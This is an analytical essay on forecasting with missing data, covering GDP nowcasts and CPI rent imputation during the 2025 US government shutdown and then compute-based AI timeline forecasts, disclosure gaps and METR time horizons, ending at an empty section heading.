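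Foreign trade is much riskier to project. On 8 January 2026, new trade and wholesale figures raised GDPNow's estimate of fourth-quarter GDP growth from 2.9 to 5.4 per cent. Net exports (exports minus imports) accounted for nearly all of the increase, according to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow Estimate for 2025* (2026). A nowcast can look steady during a data gap just because the release that would have changed it is missing.

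The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's model estimates GDP from a few common factors instead of adding up components. New York Fed economists explain that the model predicts each data release in advance, and only the difference between the release and the prediction changes the GDP estimate. For example, if the model added 0.04 points of growth for every 10,000 jobs above its prediction, an extra 50,000 jobs would raise the estimate by 0.2 points. If the release never comes, the estimate does not change but is less certain than usual.

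### GDPNow and other estimates during the shutdown

On 1 October, GDPNow's estimate of third-quarter growth was 3.8 per cent. investingLive (2025) reported that the Atlanta Fed would keep to its schedule but skip an update if no monthly data had arrived since the last one. On 7 October the estimate was still 3.8 per cent. The only new input was a private survey of purchasing managers at service companies, and the Atlanta Fed postponed the update due on 9 October. MishTalk's *GDP for 2025 Q3 May Be Delayed. What Are the Current Estimates?* (2025) lists six official reports that were missing by then, including employment and foreign trade.

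GDPNow's estimate of growth was 3.9 per cent on 27 October and 4.0 per cent by 6 November. The New York Fed's estimate on 31 October was 2.35 per cent, with an even chance that growth lay between 1.32 and 3.41 per cent, according to Fox Business' *Government shutdown blocks key GDP data release*. Calculated Risk (2025), in *Q3 GDP Tracking*, reported that Bank of America's economists left their estimate at 2.8 per cent on 14 November because no data had come in that week. It was still 2.8 per cent on 26 November, after delayed August data had lowered their estimate of consumer spending but raised their estimate of inventories. Goldman Sachs's estimate was 3.8 per cent on 19 November (Calculated Risk, 2025).

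BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025) gave the first official figure for growth, 4.3 per cent, on 23 December. Bloomberg's *US Economy Grows at Fastest Pace in Years With 4.3% GDP Gain* (2025) reported that all but one forecaster in a survey had expected less. Fox Business' *US economy grew much faster than expected in the third quarter* reported that economists in another poll had expected 3.3 per cent.

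| Estimate | Date | Growth (per cent) | Shortfall from 4.3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed | 31 October | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| GDPNow | 6 November | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 19 November | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Bank of America | 26 November | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| GDPNow, final | 16 December | 3.5 | 0.8 |

GDPNow's final estimate missed by 0.8 points, close to its average error since 2011 of 0.77 points, according to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026). Its estimate in early November was more accurate even though more of the data were missing then, but that was probably luck.

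Consumer spending was the largest known part of the miss. GDPNow's last update had it adding 1.84 points to growth (investingLive, *Atlanta Fed Q3 GDPNow forecast 3.5% vs 3.6% previously*, 2025), while BEA's figure was 2.39. The delay may have contributed to this difference, because by December BEA had data that it normally uses only for its second estimate. Its estimated increase in health-care spending, for example, was based mainly on a newly available survey of service companies. GDPNow was therefore predicting a slightly different figure from the usual first estimate.

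One quarter can't show which forecaster had the better method. BEA also measures the economy by adding up incomes, which in principle should give the same total as adding up spending. By that measure, growth was 2.4 per cent, almost exactly the New York Fed's estimate. One quarter also can't show how much the missing data reduced accuracy. GDPNow's miss for the first quarter of 2025, before the shutdown, was its largest since 2020. To measure the effect of the missing data, the Atlanta Fed could delete the same releases from past quarters, rerun the model and see how much the errors grow.

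Earlier shutdowns give little reason to distrust the official third-quarter growth figure. The St. Louis Fed's *Do Government Shutdowns Affect Subsequent Data Revisions?* (2026) found that BEA's first revisions to growth for the quarters before the three longest shutdowns from 1980 to 2019 averaged 0.40 percentage points, against 0.47 in normal times. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2026) revised third-quarter growth by only 0.1 points, to 4.4 per cent.

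### Payroll counts, restaurant bookings and state claims

Private forecasters had the same gaps to fill. 4lights' *When the Government Shuts Down, the Data Goes Dark* reported that one GDP model, which normally uses about 240 data points a quarter, was missing roughly 27 per cent of them. Many analysts turned to substitutes, such as job counts from payroll companies, restaurant bookings and the unemployment claims that individual states report.

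The best-known substitute for official employment data comes from ADP, a payroll company that estimates private employment from its clients' records. In mid-November, MNI's *US Macro Weekly* listed ADP's weekly count among the next week's main events for investors. ADP estimated that the private sector lost 32,000 jobs over the whole of November, according to a reader's comment on Econbrowser's *Deceleration in Nowcasted Final Sales to Private Domestic Purchasers, GDP [Updated]* (2025). The preliminary official figure was a gain of 50,000. The difference of 82,000 is larger than the average monthly gain from January to September, which was about 72,000. One month is too little to judge ADP's long-run accuracy, but it shows how easily a substitute can get the direction wrong when employment is barely growing.

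The same comment describes a way to estimate total employment by adding the average monthly change in government jobs, a gain of 22,000, to ADP's figure. That average would have been badly wrong in October, when federal employment fell by 162,000, mainly because workers who had accepted offers to resign came off the payroll. MishTalk had written on 4 October that about 100,000 had left, so forecasters could have anticipated the fall and subtracted those jobs.

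Unemployment claims were a poor guide to the shutdown's direct effects. By one estimate, agencies furloughed at least 670,000 federal employees, but new claims from federal workers reached only 10,064 in the week ending 18 October. Some furloughed workers were not eligible, and others did not apply. Claims may be more useful for tracking layoffs at private companies, though they still don't measure hiring.

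Restaurant bookings are available much sooner than official sales data, but they cover only a small part of the economy. They also record tables booked rather than money spent, and miss most fast food. At best they can replace the data on restaurant sales, one of several series GDPNow uses to estimate spending on services. Before using them this way, a forecaster would need to check how closely past bookings followed those sales.

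The weight on a substitute should depend on how far it has usually been from the official series. Suppose a forecaster expects November's private job growth to match the recent average of 72,000, and such forecasts are typically off by 60,000, while ADP's figure typically differs from the official one by 80,000. If the two errors are unrelated, the rule that river models use to weigh a gauge reading gives ADP a weight of 60² / (60² + 80²), or 0.36. ADP reported a loss of 32,000 jobs for November, so the combined estimate is a gain of about 35,000.

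A second payroll company's count should get less weight than this if it tends to make the same errors as ADP. Treating the two as independent would be double counting. A forecaster also double counts by adjusting for ADP and then averaging the result with another forecast that already uses ADP.

Composite indexes can also include old data that is easy to miss. Capital Spectator's *US Economy Probably Grew At Solid Pace In Q3* warned that the Weekly Economic Index might be misleading because some of its inputs, including jobless claims, had stopped updating. Forecasters who use such an index need to check the dates of its inputs as well as the date of the index.

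Forecasters should also remove substitute data once the official data return. Macrobond (2025), a data company, calculated its own proxy figures during the shutdown and announced afterwards that it would systematically replace them. Removing a substitute is harder for a forecaster who has adjusted the output by hand, because the model does not record which part of the forecast came from the substitute.

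### How September prices and April rents became October's

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collected no October survey prices for the consumer price index, the main American measure of inflation, but it needed October values to calculate November's index. BLS normally estimates a missing price from the prices of similar items collected that month. With no such prices available, its software reused the last price on record, according to BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*.

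For most goods and services, the last recorded price was from September, and the effect was brief. Suppose a shirt cost $20.00 in September, $20.20 in October and $20.40 in November. BLS used $20.00 for October, so the whole 40-cent rise appeared in November, when the recorded price was correct again.

Rents caused a longer problem because BLS surveys each home only twice a year. It divides the homes into six groups and surveys one group each month. To get that month's rent inflation, it takes the sixth root of the group's six-month change, which spreads the change evenly over the six months. For the group due in October, BLS reused the rents from its last survey in April, which made October's rent inflation zero.

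Suppose rent on a home in that group was 1,000 dollars in April 2025, 1,015 in October and 1,030 the following April. Normally, BLS would have calculated monthly rent inflation of about 0.25 per cent for this home in both October and April 2026. Because it recorded October's rent as 1,000 dollars, it instead calculated zero for October and 0.49 per cent for April, when it treated a full year's increase as six months' worth.

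From November to March, BLS surveyed the other five groups normally, so the monthly changes were right, but BLS applied them to an index that was too low. Annual rent inflation was therefore understated until April, even though November's figures came from new surveys.

In May 2026, BLS researchers Mark Bowman and Craig Brown estimated this effect by filling in October's rents in four other ways. Two used rent changes in neighbouring months, and two used the same group's changes since 2021. The table shows 12-month inflation, in per cent, for rent and for owners' equivalent rent, which estimates what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes.

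| Month | Rent, published | Rent, alternatives | Owners' rent, published | Owners' rent, alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.76 | 3.76 |
| October 2025 | 3.02 | 3.27–3.56 | 3.29 | 3.57–3.90 |
| November 2025 | 2.96 | 3.21–3.50 | 3.35 | 3.63–3.96 |
| March 2026 | 2.56 | 2.81–3.11 | 3.09 | 3.37–3.69 |
| April 2026 | 2.79 | 2.79–2.81 | 3.29 | 3.28–3.29 |

The increase in published rent inflation in April 2026 came entirely from correcting October's rents, since rent inflation was steady or fell under every alternative to the value BLS assumed for October. The alternatives all agree by April because the new survey replaces whatever value was assumed for October, so their agreement isn't evidence of which one was closest to the true October figure.

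The error was also large enough to affect core inflation, which excludes food and energy. Housing makes up more than 40 per cent of the core index, according to Tipswatch's *What's inside the foggy November inflation report?* (2025), so understating rents by 0.25 to 0.6 points lowers core inflation by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points. Wichita Liberty's *Consumer Price Index for November 2025* reports official core inflation of 2.6 per cent for the year to November.

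### How forecasters allowed for the missing rents

Analysts spotted the problem quickly. Diane Swonk, chief economist at the accounting firm KPMG, called November's inflation figure "wacky" because of the housing data. *CPI Turns Messy as Shutdown Distorts the Inflation Signal* inferred that BLS had set October's housing inflation to zero, and noted that owners' rent had been rising by about 0.31 per cent a month. That is a reasonable size for the correction, and falls within the range of 0.27 to 0.59 per cent that Bowman and Brown later calculated.

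The right correction depends on what someone is forecasting. To estimate true 12-month inflation in owners' rent, forecasters should add about 0.3 points to the published figure from October to March and nothing from April. To forecast the published monthly change, they should add nothing from November to March and about 0.3 points in April, when BLS catches up and a forecast that projects the low winter figures forward would be too low.

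The Cleveland Fed's inflation model needed monthly CPI changes for October and November that BLS had not published. The bank's *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) explains that staff used the model's own estimate for October, then calculated November's change from that estimate and the official November index. They labelled both results model-dependent and unofficial.

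This method is easy to check, but it doesn't remove the effect of the reused rents. Suppose prices truly rose 0.3 per cent in both October and November, from 100 in September to about 100.6 in November, but the reused rents lowered the November index to 100.5. If the model correctly estimates 0.3 per cent for October, the calculation leaves only 0.2 per cent for November. The shortfall from the missing rent increase now appears in November instead of October. To fix this, staff would also have had to raise the November index.

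BLS could have estimated October's rents differently, but it did not want to add untested judgement at the last minute, which people might have seen as manipulation. It would also have had to change and test its software, and a change of method that large requires public comment. These are good reasons for a statistical agency to follow its existing rule, particularly when it tells users what it has done. BLS explained that reusing old prices understates inflation when prices are rising, but Bowman and Brown's estimates of the size of the error came out after April's survey had corrected it, too late for forecasters to use.

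### Keep the model running, adjust it or withdraw it

The Atlanta Fed kept GDPNow running and told readers which data were missing. Its staff never adjust the estimate by judgement, and they don't change the code while the model is forecasting a given quarter. This makes the record easy to interpret, because every error comes from the model or its inputs. But GDPNow publishes a single number, so its 7 October estimate of 3.8 per cent looked as certain with six reports missing as it would have with all of them. A range that widened with each missed release would have been more informative than a notice alone.

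A strict rule against judgement can also cause errors when forecasters have important information that the model lacks. In early 2025, companies imported large quantities of medicines, and BEA raised its estimate of inventories to account for them. BEA mentioned the adjustment in its April GDP release, but GDPNow continued to predict revisions from the unadjusted Census Bureau data. In June it forecast a first-quarter inventory increase of 97 billion dollars, and BEA published 160 billion. Higgins calculates that the difference equalled about 1.1 percentage points of growth. A forecaster who had read the April release could have prevented much of this error.

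The Atlanta Fed better handled a surge in gold imports that quarter, which made GDPNow's growth estimate too low. The bank also published a version adjusted for gold, which still missed noticeably, but by less than the standard forecast. Publishing both let readers use the correction while preserving the original model's record. The Cleveland Fed's note served a similar purpose, although its staff changed the inputs instead of the final estimate.

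The New York Fed took a more drastic step during the pandemic and suspended its GDP nowcast on 3 September 2021. It said that volatile data had created problems for the model, according to investingLive's *New York Fed suspends GDP Nowcast model* (2021). The nowcast resumed in September 2023, after economists had rebuilt the model to react less strongly to extreme data.

The economists tested the new version by reconstructing its estimates for 2020. In early May, after the April employment figures came out, its estimate of second-quarter growth fell to −143.1 per cent, which is impossible, since output can't fall by more than 100 per cent. By the last update for the quarter, the estimate had recovered to −36.6 per cent, fairly close to the first official figure of −32.9. The test was easier than forecasting at the time would have been, because the economists already knew when the disruption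 had occurred and had added a special factor for March to September 2020.

Suspending the nowcast was reasonable because the data were arriving but the model could not process them properly, so filling in missing inputs would not have helped. But the suspension left two years without published estimates, and so no public record of how the old model would have performed as the economy settled down. In 2025 the problem was missing data, which the rebuilt model could handle, and the New York Fed kept publishing its nowcast during the shutdown.

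## What old growth rates and undisclosed figures do to AI forecasts built on training compute

Many AI forecasting models start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The best-known of these forecasting models used growth rates that proved much too low, and the companies with the most advanced AI now rarely disclose the figures that forecasters need to update them. Forecasters can't count on those figures appearing later, as many missing figures did when American statisticians went back to work after six weeks.

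### How Biological Anchors arrived at a date

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when companies would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her model, Biological Anchors, was the landmark forecast of the early 2020s. Its dates are now mostly of historical interest, but later models kept much of its structure.

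Cotra first estimated how much training compute such an AI would need. Nobody had built one, so she based her guesses on biology. For some, she started with the computing capacity of a human brain and allowed for how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. For another, she added up the computation done by every animal brain over evolutionary history. She weighted the guesses and combined them into a wide range of possible requirements.

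She then projected how much compute the largest training run would have in each year:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The first two terms give physical compute, the operations the chips perform. The third accounts for better training methods. If a new method reaches the same result with half the FLOP, algorithmic efficiency doubles, and a run with the same physical compute counts as twice as much effective compute. Transformative AI becomes possible in the year effective compute reaches the requirement.

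The model gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, wrote on his blog Cold Takes that he found the model's forecast the most informative available, but considered its many uncertain assumptions a weakness.

Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model in 2023. He kept her way of estimating the compute requirement but also modelled how AI would speed up AI research, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy estimates that AI able to do all tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 per cent of them. In his simulation, companies cross that gap in about three years because investment rises and AI takes over part of the research.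 His model's median date was 2043.

### Replacing the old growth rates

By 2026, many forecasters thought even 2043 was too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten that February, the blogger Scott Alexander traces the problem to the growth rates the forecasts assumed. He draws on a 2025 assessment of Davidson's model by John Crox, who used measurements from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but by Epoch's measurements it grew 10.7-fold.

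The old models' largest error was in algorithmic progress. They had efficiency rising by about 30 per cent a year, but in Epoch's data it tripled each year. Their figures for spending and FLOP per dollar were close to correct. They also left out the increasing length of training runs, which added to physical compute.

To see how much each error matters, suppose effective compute has to rise by ten orders of magnitude. This takes 10 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor, in years. The old figure for physical compute in this table is 3.6 divided by 1.3.

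| Inputs updated | Algorithmic growth per year | Physical compute growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Years for ten orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 18.0 |
| Physical compute only | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| Algorithms only | 3.0 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 10.9 |
| Both | 3.0 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 9.7 |

Updating the rate of algorithmic progress alone removes seven of the eight surplus years. The growth rate matters this much because the model compounds it every year, whereas an error in the starting level enters only once. If today's effective compute were ten times higher than the forecaster believed, the forecast date would move about a year earlier at the new growth rate.

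Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives about 2030 with Epoch's numbers, but Crox's assessment shows that Epoch's growth rates explain only part of the shift to that date. Crox used the online version of the model, which gave 2040 for AI able to do every job in the economy. Updating only the growth rates moved this to late 2034. Lowering only the compute that such an AI would need, from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², moved it to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028. The 2030 figure is Crox's average over scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035.

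The lower requirement came from Crox's guess that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 per cent of the work of AI research, with 1 to 10 per cent as a plausible range. Davidson's model puts six orders of magnitude between 1 per cent and 100 per cent, and on Crox's figures a system at 2.5 per cent was about 5.3 orders of magnitude short of 100 per cent. At 10.7-fold growth a year, closing that gap would take just over five years from late 2024, even without any speed-up from AI systems doing research.

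Starting from 1 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent adds only about eight months, so the starting share matters less than the width of the gap. If the gap were eight orders of magnitude, crossing it from 1 per cent would take nearly eight years. Epoch measured the growth rates, but the gap and the starting share are judgements, so the 2030 date reflects new judgements as well as newer data.

Agreement with current opinion is also weak evidence that the revised model is right. Alexander observes that 2030 matches what many people now expect, but those people have been watching the same trends. Lowering Cotra's compute requirement without changing her growth rates can also produce a date near 2030, so a plausible date doesn't show which input was wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of the model, distrusted the biological estimates altogether and expected new methods that no projection of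 algorithmic progress would capture.

Growth rates are easier to check than arrival dates because new measurements come in every year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, calls for independent researchers to compare forecasting models' predictions with outcomes as evidence accumulates. A yearly comparison would have exposed the error in the algorithmic growth rate long before anyone could test the predicted arrival date.

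### Where the old algorithmic figure came from

Cotra's source was recent when she used it. In a 2020 paper, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much compute six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The best 2019 model needed about 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet had. The compute required had halved roughly every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

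Cotra then lowered this rate using her own judgement. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow test such as image recognition, but nobody could yet train a transformative model and measure improvement on it. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. Her adjustments brought the rate down to about 1.3-fold a year, or a halving about every two and a half years.

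If she had kept the measured 1.7, ten orders of magnitude would have taken 15 years instead of 18, so her adjustment accounts for about three of the seven years that the algorithmic error added. The other four come from the source, because progress on image recognition was slower than progress in the most advanced AI. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Researchers had already found the simple improvements for easy tasks such as matching AlexNet, while harder tasks left more room for improvement.

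The main problem with the input was therefore that it was unrepresentative from the start, and her override made it worse. The input also went out of date. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for image recognition was halving about every nine months, or 2.5-fold progress a year. Putting that rate into the old model would have cut the 18 years to about 12, without any data on language models. Updating an unrepresentative series can help if the change happens to be in the right direction, but a forecaster can't know that in advance.

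Cotra left an unusually good record of her override. She named the paper, explained why she had slowed the rate, and said that others might reasonably adjust it the other way. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist used that admission to question the forecast years before the error was obvious. The record let a reader find the weakest input without rebuilding the model, though it didn't prevent the mistake.

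### How fast algorithms improve now

Epoch's newer estimate of threefold progress a year is also uncertain, because it rests on limited data from different tests and can't fully separate better training methods from better training data. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reached a similar figure of about 3.5-fold using time horizons. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

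Whitfill and his co-authors compared larger and smaller models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms, so differences in their time horizons mainly reflect training compute. Once researchers know how much compute alone lengthens the horizon, they can attribute the rest of the improvement over the years to algorithms.

Suppose that quadrupling compute within a model family doubles the time horizon, so that the horizon rises with the square root of effective compute. If the best models' horizon has been growing 3.3-fold a year, effective compute must have been growing by 3.3², or about 10.9-fold, a year. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, better algorithms must account for the remaining factor of about three.

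This is useful support for Epoch's figure, though it comes from only two model families. The researchers inferred many of the time horizons from other tests, and the relationship flattened somewhat among the largest models. Part of that flattening disappeared when they adjusted for the larger models having little training data for their size.

Some researchers think that Epoch's method overstates algorithmic progress, and Crox's most cautious scenario uses a rate of 1.5-fold a year. But reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, might have raised the rate well above threefold. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, combined growth of ten orders of magnitude would take about 14 years with algorithmic progress at 1.5-fold a year, 9.7 years at threefold and 6.4 years at tenfold.

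Cotra's model used a single value for each growth rate. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who had correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, thought this made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance of dates as early as today's typical forecast. Entering a range from 1.3 to 3 for algorithmic progress would have widened the 18-year estimate to a range of 11 to 18 years, and forecasters could have done this without knowing which end was right.

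Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a larger advantage over older designs in large models than in small ones. If other improvements also depend on size, then some of the measured algorithmic progress comes from having more compute, and would slow if compute grew more slowly.

### Why the latest growth rate may not last

Replacing 3.6 with 10.7 corrects for past growth, but the calculation also assumes that the new rate will hold for another decade. Crox estimated that physical compute could keep growing at its recent pace only until about 2030. After that, a company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to train its next model, and about as much again to serve it to customers. He therefore assumed a gradual slowdown in his main scenario.

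Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In their model, if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of time horizons. They applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI completes month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

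The same reasoning changes the ten-orders calculation. Suppose effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year for four years, and the growth rate then halves on a logarithmic scale, to about 3.3-fold a year. The first four years cover 4.1 orders of magnitude, and the remaining 5.9 take more than 11 years. The total is over 15 years, which reverses more than half of the correction to the old 18-year figure.

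Davidson's model allows for the opposite possibility, that AI systems do so much of the research that progress speeds up even if compute growth doesn't. Whitfill and his co-authors assume this doesn't happen. The disagreement is about what limits AI research. AI can make up for a shortage of people to think of and run experiments, but if chips are the limit, additional AI researchers would mostly have to wait for chips too.

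A forecaster who lowers the future growth of compute has to check how the model treats algorithmic progress. If the user enters the two growth rates separately, as in a model like Davidson's, both may need to change. In a model like Whitfill's, slower compute growth automatically lowers algorithmic growth, so lowering the algorithmic rate by hand as well would count the same slowdown twice.

### Which models have compute figures

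Forecasters can update growth rates only if somebody can still measure them. For many models, outsiders can calculate training compute from a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values that training sets inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Meta reported that the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developers of many leading models publish neither number.

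Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record of 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 35 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and 27 were closed. For each system, Costa looked for a compute estimate and for a time horizon from METR, the organisation that measures them. The counts below are calculated from the audit's totals.

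| Systems | Both figures | Compute only | Time horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (27) | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight (35) | 0 | 35 | 0 |

No closed system from 2026 in the sample had a compute estimate, and these are the models forecasters most want to extrapolate from. That leaves seven systems, all from before 2026, for estimating how capability rises with compute. Costa chose the systems in the sample, so the proportions may not hold for the whole industry, and the paper is a preprint by a single author.

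The undisclosed figures are also not a random sample, so the disclosed ones can mislead. Suppose the leading closed models are trained with 10, 40 and 160 units of compute in three successive years, and the leading open-weight models with 2, 8 and 32. If the developers of the closed models stop disclosing in the third year, the largest known figures for the three years are 10, 40 and 32. Compute seems to have fallen in the third year, although it quadrupled every year in both groups.

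Estimating a model's undisclosed training compute from its performance adds no information about compute. Suppose a forecaster fits a line through the seven systems, reads off the compute that matches a new model's time horizon, and adds the result to the dataset. The new point lies on the line by construction, so it makes the relationship look more certain than it is, and any improvement that came from better algorithms is counted as additional compute.

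Financial records provide more independent evidence. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute for 2018 to 2025 from its tax filings and Epoch's data. To convert dollars into FLOP, they had to guess which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them. The result covers experiments as well as training runs, so it measures the company's overall growth better than the growth of any one model's training compute. By Epoch's estimates, OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, while training GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, cost around $400 million.

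### Carrying the Grok 4 estimate forward

When a current figure is missing, a forecaster can start from the last one and allow for growth. Epoch estimated that Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Suppose a forecaster needs the training compute of a leading model 1.4 years later, at the start of December 2026, and has no newer estimate.

| Assumed growth per year | Multiplier over 1.4 years | Training compute (FLOP) |
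|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2.5-fold | 3.6 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Fivefold | 9.5 | 4.8 × 10²⁷ |

A forecaster who leaves the old figure in place assumes that growth has stopped. That could be true of a company that is using its new chips for experiments or to serve customers. Fivefold growth is near the top of the rates that Epoch has reported for large training runs, and 2.5-fold growth allows for a marked slowdown. Without other evidence, 1.8 × 10²⁷ is a sensible central figure, but the forecaster should publish the range with it.

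The starting estimate is uncertain too. If it is typically off by a factor of 2 and the assumed growth by a factor of 3, and the two errors are independent, the square-root rule on a logarithmic scale gives a combined error of a factor of about 3.7. Around an estimate of 1.8 × 10²⁷, the range is about 5 × 10²⁶ to 7 × 10²⁷.

The growth assumption matters far more if the forecaster also projects it into the future than if they use it only to estimate December's level. In the December estimate, the gap between the lowest and highest figures in the table equals about one year of progress at 10.7-fold growth. In a projection where algorithms improve threefold a year, ten more orders of magnitude would take 21 years with no growth in physical compute, 11 years if physical compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and 8.5 years if it grows fivefold.

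### Why GPT-5 is a warning against automatic extrapolation

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. A forecaster who assumed that training compute grows fivefold a year would have expected GPT-5 to use about twice as much as GPT-4.5, but it probably used less than GPT-4.5 did. OpenAI seems to have started from a smaller model and put more of its effort into reinforcement learning, which at that point improved performance with fewer resources than another increase in size.

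GPT-5 was nonetheless the more capable model on many tests. A forecaster would have overestimated its training compute either by extrapolating from earlier models or by inferring it from GPT-5's performance. Models can also use more computation while answering a question, which improves the answer but isn't counted in training compute. Alexander identifies this change, which began around 2024, as one of only two real breaks in the trends, though he doubts that it explains much of Cotra's error.

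The episode shows that a company's next product need not be its largest training run, let alone the industry's, but it doesn't show that training compute has stopped growing. A trend fitted to the largest run so far can never fall, whereas compute can rise or fall from one product to the next. Forecasters who carry a figure forward should therefore say which of the two they are estimating. The Grok 4 calculation works better as an estimate of the largest run by any company than as an estimate of xAI's next model.

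When a company changes how it trains its AI models, the relationship between training compute and capability may change too. If a statistical model assumes that capability rises only with training compute, entering GPT-5's true compute would make it predict a drop in capability, and the forecaster would have to re-estimate the model.

### What data-centre power can reveal

Electricity supply is harder to hide than training compute. Data centres need permits, grid connections and cooling equipment, and outsiders can see much of the construction in satellite images. The power available at a site limits how many chips can run there, and so how large a training run can be.

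A site that draws 100 megawatts can run about 71,000 chips if each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, the site performs about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ a second. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that comes to 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

At the same efficiency, a 90-day run of 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 800 megawatts, and one of 4.8 × 10²⁷ would need nearly 2,200. If the forecaster knows that no company has more than 1,000 megawatts available for one run, the highest of the three estimates for December becomes hard to believe. Reaching it would require either chips twice as efficient as those assumed here and a somewhat longer run, or several sites working together.

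Power is much less informative about what a company did. The same 100 megawatts could support one long training run, hundreds of small experiments or a chatbot with millions of users. If a run might last from two to six months and use between a quarter and all of the chips, the possible compute totals differ by a factor of 12, a wider range than extrapolating from Grok 4 gives. Power figures therefore work best as an upper limit on an estimate from another source.

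Power supply arrangements can also give early notice of a change in compute growth, because companies make them well before they train on a site. If a series of projects were cancelled, a forecaster would have reason to lower the assumed growth rate before any new model appeared, unless they had already lowered it for the same spending cuts.

### Asking companies for the missing figures

Companies could supply figures that outsiders can't infer from power or spending. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how they divide compute among uses. Governments could collect these figures in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals, while independent groups continue to make estimates from public sources.

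Confidential reports would help officials more than other forecasters. Costa points out that even complete private records don't fill gaps in the public record. Published industry totals would be a reasonable compromise for companies that don't want competitors to know the size of a particular run. The totals would show how fast training compute is growing overall without revealing the figure for the next GPT or Grok. Long-range forecasts depend far more on that growth rate than on any single model's compute.

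## How a new AI task-length measurement overtook a forecasting survey

Forecasters who lack compute figures for recent AI models can extrapolate from measured performance instead. Many use time horizons from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models on software tasks, but these also go out of date quickly. In May 2026, METR published a new record while the Forecasting Research Institute was still surveying people about how high the record would go. The new record was twice the figure the survey had started from.

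### From task results to a time horizon

METR's suite has about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. To find a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no such times, someone estimates the length. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

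chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Setting the chance to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives

80 per cent horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon is about 1.2 hours. With the same *h* and a steeper curve (*β* = 1), it is 3 hours.

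The two horizons can therefore move in opposite directions. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 after changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this change only improved the model's results, the 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. The 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

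### Which answers came before the new figure

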